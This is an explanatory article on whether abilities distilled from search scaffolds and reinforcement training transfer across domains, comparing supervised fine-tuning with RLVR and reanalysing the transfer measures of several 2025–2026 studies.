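# Do skills distilled from narrow search and agent systems transfer to other domains?

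## What is being distilled, and what counts as transfer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often get more out of a model by wrapping it in a program, called a *scaffold* or, in some papers, a *harness*, that calls it many times, runs the code it writes, scores the results and decides what to try next. The model loses this gain when it works without the scaffold. Developers can keep some of that gain through *distillation*, which means training the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that the model does unaided what it, or a stronger model, did with a scaffold. The term comes from the older practice of training a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher".

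Scaffolds of this kind need an automatic way to tell good output from bad, so the training material comes mostly from mathematics, programming, games and other fields where a computer can check the answer. *Transfer* is the effect of training on a student's performance at kinds of task that were absent from the training, and it can be positive, zero or negative. Tests are *in-domain* if they use the kinds of task the student was trained on, and *out-of-domain* otherwise.

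### From a search to a trained model

In one packing puzzle, the goal is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. No formula gives the best arrangement, but a short program can check that a proposed arrangement is valid and add up its radii.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold from Google DeepMind for problems of this sort. A user supplies a crude first program and a scoring function. In each round, the scaffold picks an earlier program from its database and prompts the model to change it, showing the model other past attempts and their scores. It then runs the changed program, scores the result, and stores the program with its score. Good programs become starting points for later ones, and the scores climb over many rounds, although the model's weights don't change.

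A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with the model's steps, tool calls, results and score. A user who only wants a good packing can discard the trajectories, but Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, kept them as training material. They ran an open-source evolutionary scaffold on 371 optimization tasks, with a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family as the teacher, and recorded 172,997 trajectories, each covering a single round of search. They removed 6,321 with unreliable scores (crashes, timeouts, or a missing score for the parent program), 1,575 in which the new program failed to run properly, and 8,370 that were too long, leaving 156,731.

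Of the remaining trajectories, 61,802 (39 percent) improved the score, and these made up most of the training data. The selection of trajectories greatly affected results on the Erdős minimum overlap problem, an open question in number theory where a lower score is better. An untrained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.404. It scored 0.381 after training on only the improving trajectories, but 0.492 after training on every kind, which was worse than with no training.

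Each kept trajectory becomes a training example. The input is what the teacher saw (the task, the parent program, earlier scores, error messages), and the target is the program the teacher wrote next. After training, the developer can remove the scaffold, ask the student directly for a packing program, and score it. Lee and colleagues mostly skipped this test and put their students back into a search scaffold, so their results concern improving the model used within a search system. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced the specialised scaffold with a minimal one that had a command line. The student's average success under this minimal scaffold rose from 23.3 to 44.3 percent.

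### Imitation and reinforcement

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate given texts, such as successful trajectories. For every response y_t in a trajectory, the procedure adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write y_t after the context c_t that came before it. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | c_t),

where π_θ(y_t | c_t) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that response.

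This sum does not separate the useful parts of a trajectory from the accidental ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to adapt a repository (a project's collection of code) to a new release of a library. The agent reproduces the failure, replaces an outdated function everywhere, finds that the full test suite now fails somewhere else, undoes the change, adds a small local wrapper and runs all the tests again. The wrapper is useless in any other repository, but the habit of keeping edits local, testing widely and undoing bad changes could be useful in almost all of them. A student can lower its training loss by learning either, so transfer depends largely on how much of each it learns.

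*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) supplies no solutions to copy. The model makes its own attempts, a program checks the results, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. "Well" is usually relative to other attempts at the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this comparison in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) under the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. There a trained reward model did the scoring, where RLVR uses a checking program. In the right-or-wrong version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, attempt i earns a reward r_i of 1 or 0, and its advantage is

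A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If only one attempt in eight is right, it gets +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight fail, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason to suspect that RLVR mainly strengthens things the model could already sometimes do. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

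RLVR data are *on-policy*, meaning that the current model generates the text. Text from a teacher, or from an earlier version of the same model, is *off-policy*. The difference matters most for agents, which act step by step in an *environment*, a simulated or real setting with its own actions, observations and scoring. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a teacher searches for a document and then summarises it. A student imitating the teacher leaves out a required argument in the search call and gets an error message instead of a document. Error-free demonstrations don't show what to do next. Training on the student's own attempts covers such situations, but it requires constantly generating new attempts.

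The source of the training text and the learning signal are separate choices. Developers can run SFT on a model's own successful attempts, and a teacher can correct attempts that the student made. An experiment that compares SFT on a teacher's solutions with RLVR changes both at once. If RLVR transfers better, that result alone does not show whether SFT did worse because it relies on imitation or because the teacher wrote the text.

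### Earlier forms of the idea

The loop of searching, imitating and searching again predates language-model agents. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) built it for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. The expert was a slow tree search that simulated 10,000 games per move, and the apprentice was a fast neural network that learned to predict the expert's moves. Playing without search, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. A search guided by the apprentice won 97 percent of its games against the unguided version. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes how a search plans from one position and learns nothing that carries over to another, while a network can generalise across positions. The Hex experiments covered only positions from that game, on a nine-by-nine board.

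Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, brought the loop to language models. Their model wrote out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. For questions the model got wrong, they revealed the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained as if there had been no hint. A model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5 percent on a test of common sense, against 73.0 for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. Zelikman and colleagues also showed that filtering followed by imitation approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0: a wrong attempt simply drops out of the sum. (In GRPO it pushes the model the other way.)

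In 2025 Novikov and colleagues suggested distilling the extra performance that AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, gets from its base models into the next generation of those models. They called this "a natural next step" that would be valuable in itself and would likely improve the next AlphaEvolve too. This was a proposal for later work, and it leaves open how far the benefit would extend beyond the searched problems.

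### Five distances

We need a way to measure how far a skill transfers, because a test can differ from the training task by as little as a change of numbers or as much as a change of profession.

| Distance | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of the same task | Only the particular case | Ye and colleagues used 300 spreadsheet tasks for training and tested on 100 others |
| New scaffold or answer format | The tools, the prompts or the form of the reply | A model trained with a file editor and a test runner gets only a command line |
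| New task in the same domain | The goal and the scoring function | From packing circles in a square to spreading points over a sphere |
| New domain with checkable answers | The subject, though a program can still score the result | From competition mathematics to programming |
| Open-ended work | No program can settle whether the result is good | From speeding up a given piece of code to choosing a research question and defending the answer |

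The order is rough because changing the scaffold can matter more than it seems to when compared with changing the task. In a controlled study of coding agents by Le and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, swapping the scaffold at test time changed performance more than the choice of training method did. Training on feedback from several scaffolds did not help the agents with a minimal scaffold they had never used.

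A *held-out task*, which developers keep out of training to use as a test, can also closely resemble the training tasks. Of the 371 tasks that Lee and colleagues collected, 44 are symbolic-regression problems about physical oscillations, in which the model looks for a formula that fits given data. Holding out one of these leaves 43 similar problems in the training set. Luo and colleagues recommend holding out the unit that the claim is about. For a debugging skill that should work across projects, that unit is a whole repository, because two records of the same repair can share the solution.

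Transfer to open-ended work differs in kind from the other steps because the system that produced the training data doesn't work there. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, and they put tasks that require manual experiments outside its scope. In open-ended work, human or model judges have to replace the evaluator, and their errors affect the measurement.

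### Four explanations for a gain

Suppose a model trained only on mathematics scores higher on science questions. The least interesting explanation is a *learned answer format*. If the grading program accepts only a boxed final answer, the original model may work out the right answer but lose the point by stating it mid-sentence. Mathematics training teaches the model to finish and box its answer, so its science score rises even though its science has not improved. To test for this, researchers can regrade both models' replies, accepting any clear statement of the answer, or show the original model a few examples of the required format. Either method removes a gain that came from the format but leaves other kinds of gain.

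*Elicitation* means making a model use an ability it already had, rather than teaching it a new one. The usual test for it is to give the untrained model more tries. *Pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty therefore has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in fifty tries. When the untrained model's pass@k catches up with the trained model's as k grows, training has mostly made rare successes common. This is valuable in practice but is weaker evidence of new skill. The test fails when repeated guessing is likely to hit the right answer. Blind guessing on four-option questions, for example, has a pass@10 of 94 percent.

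A more hopeful possibility is a *shared procedure*, such as checking an intermediate result or abandoning a stalled approach, which the model learned on the training tasks and now applies elsewhere. Finding that the trained model checks more often is not enough to show this, since the checking may not improve its answers. A stronger test is to train a second model on the same amount of similar material with the procedure edited out, and see whether the gain on the science questions disappears. Luo and colleagues ask for this kind of match in data volume and training budget, to separate the effect of one ingredient from the effect of more training. Ye and colleagues ran a related comparison on their own training domains. Their scaffold-guided corrections gave 30 percent success, while other sources of training data, including trajectories taken directly from a stronger model and corrections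 made without the scaffold's guidance, gave between 3 and 15 percent.

The same gain can involve both a shared procedure and elicitation. For example, a model may already have been able to backtrack but rarely did so before training. Pass@k helps determine whether the ability is new, and the edited training set helps determine what made the gain transfer.

Finally, *test material may have leaked into training*. The science questions, or close copies, could be in the teacher's trajectories or in the web text used for pretraining. If they were in the web text, the model had already seen them before distillation, so comparing it with the distilled model does not rule out leakage, because distillation may only have improved its recall. Researchers can check for this with questions written after the data was collected, or with old questions whose quantities have been changed so that a remembered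 answer is wrong. Gains from leakage disappear on these questions, while gains from format, elicitation or procedure should remain.

### The size of a transfer

A real gain can look large or small depending on how transfer is calculated. Suppose a model improves from 40 to 60 percent on the source tasks it was trained on, and from 50 to 54 percent on a target domain. The absolute transfer is 4 points. The relative gains are 20/40 = 0.50 on the source and 4/50 = 0.08 on the target, so the ratio of target to source is 0.16. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) average such relative gains over groups of benchmarks and express the ratio as a percentage, which they call the Transferability Index.

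A few changes to the invented numbers show how the ratio behaves.

| Source score | Target score | Absolute transfer | Ratio of relative gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 50 to 54 | +4 | 0.16 |
| 40 to 42 | 50 to 54 | +4 | 1.6 |
| 40 to 60 | 5 to 9 | +4 | 1.6 |
| 40 to 38 | 50 to 46 | −4 | 1.6 |

In the second row, the ratio is ten times higher because training barely improved scores on the training tasks. In the third, it is high because the target score started near zero, and in the last, because dividing one loss by another gives a positive number. The problem of low starting scores also occurs in real data. One of Huan and colleagues' models has an index of 741.5 percent, nearly all of it from a single benchmark on which the score rose from 10.7 to 69.3.

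Absolute points also mislead because equal gains can remove very different shares of the remaining errors. Going from 94 to 98 removes two thirds of them, while going from 50 to 54 removes 8 percent. A 4-point gain could also easily be luck on a test of 100 independent questions, where a score near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.6 points for each score and about 2.2 for the difference between two separate samples, so a 4-point gain is still borderline.

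## Training on mathematics alone, by imitation and by reinforcement

Huan and colleagues studied how training on mathematics affects performance in other subjects. They compared imitation (SFT) with reinforcement (RLVR), first in released models and then by training one model both ways on the same problems. In 2025, they concluded that mathematical gains from reinforcement transfer to other domains, while imitation often damages abilities that have little to do with mathematics. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they attributed the difference to whether a model trains on its own text or on another model's.

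### The audit of released models

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on twelve benchmarks. Four cover mathematics. Four more ("other reasoning") cover science, programming, planning and medical examinations. The last four ("non-reasoning") cover skills such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. For each of the last two groups, they calculated a Transferability Index to measure transfer from mathematics. A negative value means that the group's scores fell while mathematics scores improved.

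They list indices for nine models trained by SFT and six trained by reinforcement. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models have negative indices, from −3 to −166, while five of the six reinforcement models have positive ones. On other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine SFT models have positive indices, so imitation usually helped with science, programming or planning.

Seven of the nine SFT models started as assistants already trained to follow instructions, while all six reinforcement models started as base models, which have not yet had that training. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7, while SimpleRL-7B, a reinforcement model of the same size, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. Their final scores are almost equal, but the difference in their starting scores contributes to their indices of −35 and +11. The reinforcement model with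 the highest starting score, DAPO-Qwen-32B, fell from 83.8 to 59.8.

One pair in the audit avoids this problem. General-Reasoner is a reinforcement-trained model built on Qwen3-14B-Base, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter base model. Huan and colleagues used SFT to train a counterpart from the same base on 232,000 examples, which also covered subjects such as chemistry and business. On IFEval, the base model scores 69.2, the SFT model 31.7 and the reinforcement model 72.0. But the reinforcement model scores lower than the base model on two of the four non-reasoning benchmarks, falling from 67.7 to 51.2 on common-sense questions about time. The 2025 version of the paper lists the reinforcement model's non-reasoning index as +38.9, although calculating the index from the scores in that version gives about −6.

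### One set of problems, two kinds of training

For the controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues again started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they had a larger teacher model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions and kept only those that ended in the right answer. They trained one student on solutions written in the teacher's "thinking" mode, in which it writes long exploratory reasoning before its reply, and another on solutions written with this mode off. For RLVR, the base model made 16 attempts at each problem without seeing a teacher's solution, and GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, rewarded correct final answers.

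| Benchmark | What it tests | Base | SFT, thinking teacher | SFT, non-thinking teacher | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics, mixed topics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
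| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare examinations | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Recognising invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

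RLVR raised the average mathematics score from the base model's 27.7 to 53.8, and SFT on the thinking teacher's solutions raised it to 49.8. A failure to learn mathematics therefore does not explain why the two models' results differ outside mathematics. The student of the non-thinking teacher averaged only 32.2.

Programming gives the clearest evidence of transfer from RLVR. Training on mathematics raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.9 points under RLVR and lowered it by 7.8 under SFT with the thinking teacher. The two methods differed little on science, where GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 15.1 points under RLVR and 13.3 under SFT. On IFEval, RLVR left the score almost unchanged, while both SFT students lost about 27 points.

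Huan and colleagues matched the number of problems but not the amount of compute. Each SFT student trained on about 70,000 solutions, or one and a half passes through the data. RLVR made 140 updates with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts problems, RLVR covered about 72,000 problems and, with 16 attempts at each, trained on more than a million texts.

### Recalculating the Transferability Index

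For a group g containing |B_g| benchmarks, the mean relative gain is

ΔR_g = (1/|B_g|) Σ_b (R_b^model − R_b^base) / R_b^base,

where R_b is the score on benchmark b. The index for that group is

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math.

For RLVR, the average relative gain on math (ΔR_math) is 1.76, or 176 percent. The relative gains on the non-reasoning benchmarks are 1.82 for CoQA, 0.09 for MC-TACO, 0.01 for IFEval and 0.14 for HaluEval, which average 0.52 and give an index of 29. CoQA accounts for 88 percent of that average because its base score was only 10.0, which makes its relative gain large. ACPBench's low base score of 10.7 has the same effect on the other-reasoning group.

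| Training and group | Index in the 2025 version | Index from the formula | Index without the dominant benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, other reasoning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 (without ACPBench) |
| SFT, other reasoning | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 (without ACPBench) |
| RLVR, non-reasoning | 29.3 | 29.3 | 4.6 (without CoQA) |
| SFT, non-reasoning | −41.2 | −41.2 | −37.4 (without CoQA) |

The SFT rows are for the student of the thinking teacher. On other reasoning, the 2025 version reports RLVR 11 points ahead, but applying its own formula gives SFT a slight lead. Without ACPBench, RLVR is ahead again, at a much lower level. The 2025 version also lists RLVR's average score on other reasoning as 60.0, although the four scores average 51.0. The 60.0 is probably a mistake, since the 5.1-point lead over SFT printed beneath it fits an average of 51.

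The denominator is also fragile, because the two AIME contests, with 30 questions each, supply 91 percent of RLVR's relative gain in mathematics. Changes in points are easier to interpret. Without ACPBench, RLVR gained an average of 9.5 points on the other three reasoning benchmarks and SFT gained 0.9. Without CoQA, RLVR gained 4 points on the other three non-reasoning benchmarks and SFT lost 30.

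### Lost ability or a different way of answering

The base model's score of 10.7 on ACPBench is a doubtful measure of its planning ability. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions, and random guessing would score higher than 10.7 percent if each question had nine or fewer options. The base model must often have given answers that the grading program could not read. After training, all three students scored between 65 and 69, whatever the method. Most of this gain probably came from learning to state an answer clearly, which any training on problems with a checked final answer might teach.

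CoQA has a similar problem. The task is to answer questions about a given passage, yet Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is already trained as an assistant, scores only 9.4. The wording or length of its answers is a more likely cause than an inability to read, so the RLVR model's rise to 28.2 is weak evidence that it became better at conversation.

Answer format may also explain many of the losses after SFT. Huan and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's own assistant built on the same base, with its thinking mode on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference comes from how the model answers.

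| Benchmark | SFT student, thinking teacher | Qwen3-14B, thinking on | Qwen3-14B, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 1.7 | 2.6 | 44.1 |
| IFEval | 42.3 | 42.9 | 90.5 |
| HaluEval | 2.3 | 5.5 | 70.7 |
| MC-TACO | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.9 |

Qwen3-14B scores almost 48 points lower on IFEval with thinking on than with it off, even though the model itself is unchanged. On three of the four benchmarks, the SFT student scores about the same as Qwen3-14B does with thinking on, so it may have kept much of the ability that its lower scores suggest it lost. The exception is MC-TACO, where the student scores far below Qwen3-14B in either mode. This explanation also fits the student of the non-thinking teacher less well, because that student also dropped on IFEval, to 41.4, without having copied any long exploratory reasoning.

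A change in how a model answers can still make it less useful. In one example, Huan and colleagues asked each model for a resignation email and told it to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The RLVR model repeated the request and wrote the email. The SFT model opened with "Okay, so I need to write an email" and then repeatedly reconsidered what the instructions meant, for more than 3,000 tokens.

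Thinking aloud does not alone explain the fall in programming, because it helps Qwen3-14B, which scores 81.0 on LiveCodeBench with thinking on and 51.8 with it off. The SFT student imitated this kind of long reasoning and still scored below the base model. It may have lost some programming ability or picked up the style of long reasoning without the control needed to finish.

### Smaller shifts after reinforcement

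Huan and colleagues suggested that RLVR transfers better because it changes less of what the model had already learned. They measured these changes inside the network and in its output.

For the internal measure, they gave the model the same questions before and after training and recorded each layer's activations (the numbers passing through the network). They reduced these to two coordinates per layer using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then averaged the coordinates over the layers and measured how far the average had moved. On mathematics it moved 8.5 units after RLVR and 19.2 after SFT on the thinking teacher's solutions. On non-reasoning tasks the distances were almost the same, 36.9 and 38.2, even though one model kept its IFEval score and the other lost 27 points.

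Results from other models in the study weaken the case for using this measure as a guide to forgetting. With thinking off, Qwen3-14B moved 129.8 units from the base on non-reasoning tasks, further than either SFT student, yet it had the best IFEval score of all. DAPO-Qwen-32B moved only 1.1 units but lost 24 points on IFEval. Two 32-billion-parameter SFT models, S1.1 and LIMO, both moved 7.5 units from the same starting model, but S1.1 lost 26 points on IFEval and LIMO lost 3.

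The two methods differ more clearly on the output measures. One of these, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions diverge. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.019 between the base and RLVR models, and 0.283 between the base model and the student of the non-thinking teacher. GRPO's usual penalty for drift does not explain the small divergence, because Huan and colleagues had turned it off. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was 50 times higher for SFT and may explain some of the gap.

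They also checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token the trained models wrote. In a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens in the RLVR model's solution had changed rank, against 390 in the SFT model's. Both models reached the right answer, but the SFT model found it early, then looked for a mistake and solved the equations again several times. Its much longer reply inflates the count, but many of the shifted tokens were words from the teacher's style, such as "wait" and "alternatively".

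### Who writes the training text

There is a mathematical reason to expect SFT on a teacher's text to change a model more. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that imitation can be written as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. For a context c and a teacher's text y*,

∇ log π(y* | c) = E_{y∼π} [ (1[y = y*] / π(y* | c)) ∇ log π(y | c) ].

The left side is the direction in which SFT moves the weights. On the right, the model samples a text y and receives a reward only if y matches the teacher's text exactly. The reward is one divided by the probability the model gave that text, so it is 2 for a probability of one half and 1,000 for a probability of one in a thousand. SFT therefore pushes as strongly towards text the model would almost never write as towards text it would often write, whereas RLVR can reinforce only text the model does write.

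This argument applies most strongly to off-policy text. A model that imitates its own correct solutions mostly learns from text to which it already gave a reasonable probability. The 2025 experiment could not isolate this effect because its RLVR model differed from its SFT students in both the learning signal and the source of the text.

For the ICML version, Huan and colleagues added ablations, experiments that each change one ingredient of the training. They still found that reinforcement-trained models transfer better than SFT models, but now attribute this mainly to on-policy training, whether supervised or by reinforcement. This changes the practical lesson of the 2025 version, because a developer who wants mathematics training to help elsewhere could keep SFT, the simpler method, and replace the teacher's solutions with correct ones written by the model itself. STaR, the self-training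 loop described earlier, already works roughly this way. But a model can supply such solutions only for problems it sometimes solves.

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* suggests that training on a teacher's text can harm a student even when the text's subject is irrelevant. The researchers trained several students on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests, and the students' scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following often fell. A small amount of further training to restore the students' original reasoning style, using material unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance. Since this training did not reteach the abilities, SFT had probably not erased them. The result is consistent with the Qwen3-14B comparison, in which changing only the answering mode lowered scores.

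Off-policy training may also look worse than it is if researchers stop it early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance outside the training domain can fall at first, then recover and improve as SFT continues, depending on the data and the base model. In the 2025 experiment by Huan and colleagues, the SFT students made only one and a half passes through their data, so some of their performance losses outside mathematics could be temporary. Longer training would test this, but the SFT and RLVR models would no longer be matched in the number of problems seen.

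### Keeping old abilities and gaining new ones

A model that scores 70 on IFEval both before and after mathematics training has kept its ability to follow instructions, but shows no transfer from the training to that task. It would still score 28 points higher than an SFT model that fell to 42. Comparing RLVR only with SFT does not distinguish retention from transfer, so both models need to be compared with the base model.

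Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, looked for such differences in narrower skills. They built a benchmark of problems that each test mainly one skill: calculation, listing every possible case, simulating a process step by step, recalling a fact, or finding an error in a solution. They tested Qwen3-14B-Base and its SFT and RLVR versions, along with smaller models, at several stages of training. RLVR kept the skills fairly balanced. SFT often raised one skill, usually calculation or error-finding, while case-listing and step-by-step simulation fell below the base model. The gain in error-finding may partly reflect style, because a correct answer counted only if the model also made its self-check explicit, and SFT on a thinking teacher's text encourages phrases that do this.

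Bai and colleagues found that mathematics training transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks under either method. This fits the index of about 5 calculated without CoQA better than the original 29. The two studies share an author and have similar training setups, so they are not fully independent evidence. Bai and colleagues also found that SFT and RLVR changed a similar proportion of the model's weights, which is another reason to doubt that the amount of internal change explains forgetting.

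In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller base models with each method on the same mathematics data. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 before training, 76.1 after RLVR and 30.1 after SFT, so RLVR preserved its ability but did not improve it. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 20.1, near chance, to 50.5 after RLVR. As with ACPBench, the low starting score suggests that some of this gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from transfer. On the other four general benchmarks, RLVR raised scores by an average of 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base.

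Shi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a sparse crosscoder, a network that reconstructs the activations of several models from one shared set of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has separate weights for each model. A feature is shared if its weights are about equally large for the base and trained models, and was introduced by training if nearly all the weight is on the trained model's side. Most features were shared after either method. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which settled early in training, while RLVR made smaller changes that continued throughout.

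To find the features behind RLVR's gains, they collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RLVR model got right. They measured which features were more active in the RLVR model at the last token, and kept those that stood out on every task. Turning these features off in the RLVR model substantially reduced its performance on other tasks, and turning them up in the base model improved its performance, including on tasks not used to choose the features.

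This is stronger evidence than a correlation between drift and forgetting, because Shi and colleagues changed the features directly and the scores changed. It also suggests elicitation, since an untrained model that improves when a few features are turned up probably had much of the ability already. But the experiment does not test the on-policy explanation, because it again compares reinforcement with imitation of full solutions. A feature that merely made a model finish with a readable answer could also pass every step of the selection, because it would be active at the end of a reply, useful on every task and missing when the base model failed. Repeating the search using only questions that the base model answered readably but incorrectly would rule this out.

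## Training on one domain and testing on the others

Researchers train copies of one model on different domains, then test every copy on every domain. They do this to tell whether mathematics is an unusually useful subject to train on or just an unusually easy one to improve, which training on mathematics alone cannot show. The results form a *transfer matrix*, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. Each row shows how widely training on one domain helps, and each column shows how readily one domain improves from training on others.

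Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Breaking Barriers* that gains from RLVR mostly stay in the training domain or transfer to domains that need similar reasoning. This appears to contradict what Huan and colleagues concluded from their mathematics-only experiment, but much of the conflict comes from the models, tests and measures that the two groups chose.

### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues first compared 18 open-weight models with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks. Four tested mathematics, seven tested programming, and five tested "knowledge-intensive" reasoning (law, finance, medicine and checking statements against tables). A benchmark counted as in-domain if the model's reinforcement training had covered that domain. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in-domain and fell by 3.19 points out-of-domain.

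For each model, the change over a group of benchmarks is

Δ = Σ_t N_t R_t (A_t^after − A_t^before) / Σ_t N_t R_t,

where N_t is the number of questions in benchmark t, R_t is the number of times the model took it, and A_t is its accuracy. Long benchmarks therefore count for more. One model improved on six of its nine out-of-domain benchmarks, including a rise from 11.4 to 80.1 on school mathematics, yet its out-of-domain change is −23.3. It fell from 61.7 to 17.5 on LegalBench, a collection of legal questions. Its two other losses were under 8 points, so LegalBench must carry more than 40 percent of the weight.

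That model comes from Absolute Zero, a project in which models train on coding problems they make up themselves. Two Absolute Zero models gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in-domain, and without them the in-domain average is −0.2. Three models lost between 23 and 28 points out-of-domain, and without them the out-of-domain average is +1.3. Medians are a fairer comparison, because these averages exclude extremes on only one side and a few models cannot move a median far. The medians are +1.7 in-domain and −2.5 out-of-domain, so a typical model gained or lost only a few points, but 13 of the 18 models still did better in-domain than out-of-domain.

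Some of the extreme changes probably reflect whether the grading program could parse the answers. The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model started from a base model that scored 0.5 percent on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, while the 3-billion-parameter version of the same base scored 67.3 percent. Another model, trained on code and mathematics, fell from 64.2 to 7.1 percent on TabFact, where guessing whether a table supports each statement would score about 50 percent.

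This also affects the evidence for transfer between mathematics and code. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points on mathematics and 4.8 on code. The five models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics, but three of them are Absolute Zero models with very low starting scores. Models trained on mathematics, code or both lost an average of 0.3 points on the knowledge-intensive tests.

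### One small model trained three ways

Released models differ in their data, algorithms and earlier training, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained by SFT to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy on each of three domains (mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy questions), with one pass through 40,000 problems per domain.

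The table gives the change in the simple average of the benchmark scores, so that every benchmark counts equally.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Using their own weighting, Hu and colleagues report changes of +3.1 in-domain and −1.8 out-of-domain for the copy trained on mathematics. None of the three copies improved significantly on its other two domains combined. Training on mathematics helped a little with code, but training on code did not help with mathematics, so the two-way transfer seen in the released models did not reappear.

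The losses on knowledge-heavy tests after mathematics training come mostly from FinBench, a finance benchmark, where the score fell from 52.0 to 44.7. The average change on the other four tests is zero. The LegalBench score barely changed (58.6 to 58.5), and in medicine, PubMedQA rose from 61.6 to 63.6 while MedQA fell from 26.1 to 23.3. FinBench also fell after code training and after knowledge training, so the cause may be something that all three runs share. Mathematics training brought no general benefit in law, finance or medicine, but the evidence that it did harm outside finance is weak.

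Training on knowledge-heavy questions lowered the average score on knowledge-heavy tests, even though the training reward rose by 71 percent. The tests covered a few professions rather than the broad range of subjects in the training questions, so they were only loosely "in-domain."

Hu and colleagues explain their results by the similarity of the reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as setup, planning, execution, checking and so on. To compare two domains, they used the Jeffreys divergence,

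J(P, Q) = Σ_i (p_i − q_i) log(p_i / q_i),

where p_i and q_i are the shares of step type i in each domain. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. This fits the transfer from mathematics to code. But J is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why knowledge training helped with mathematics and mathematics training did not help with knowledge. Nor did the knowledge scores fall further after code training than after mathematics training, as the divergences would suggest.

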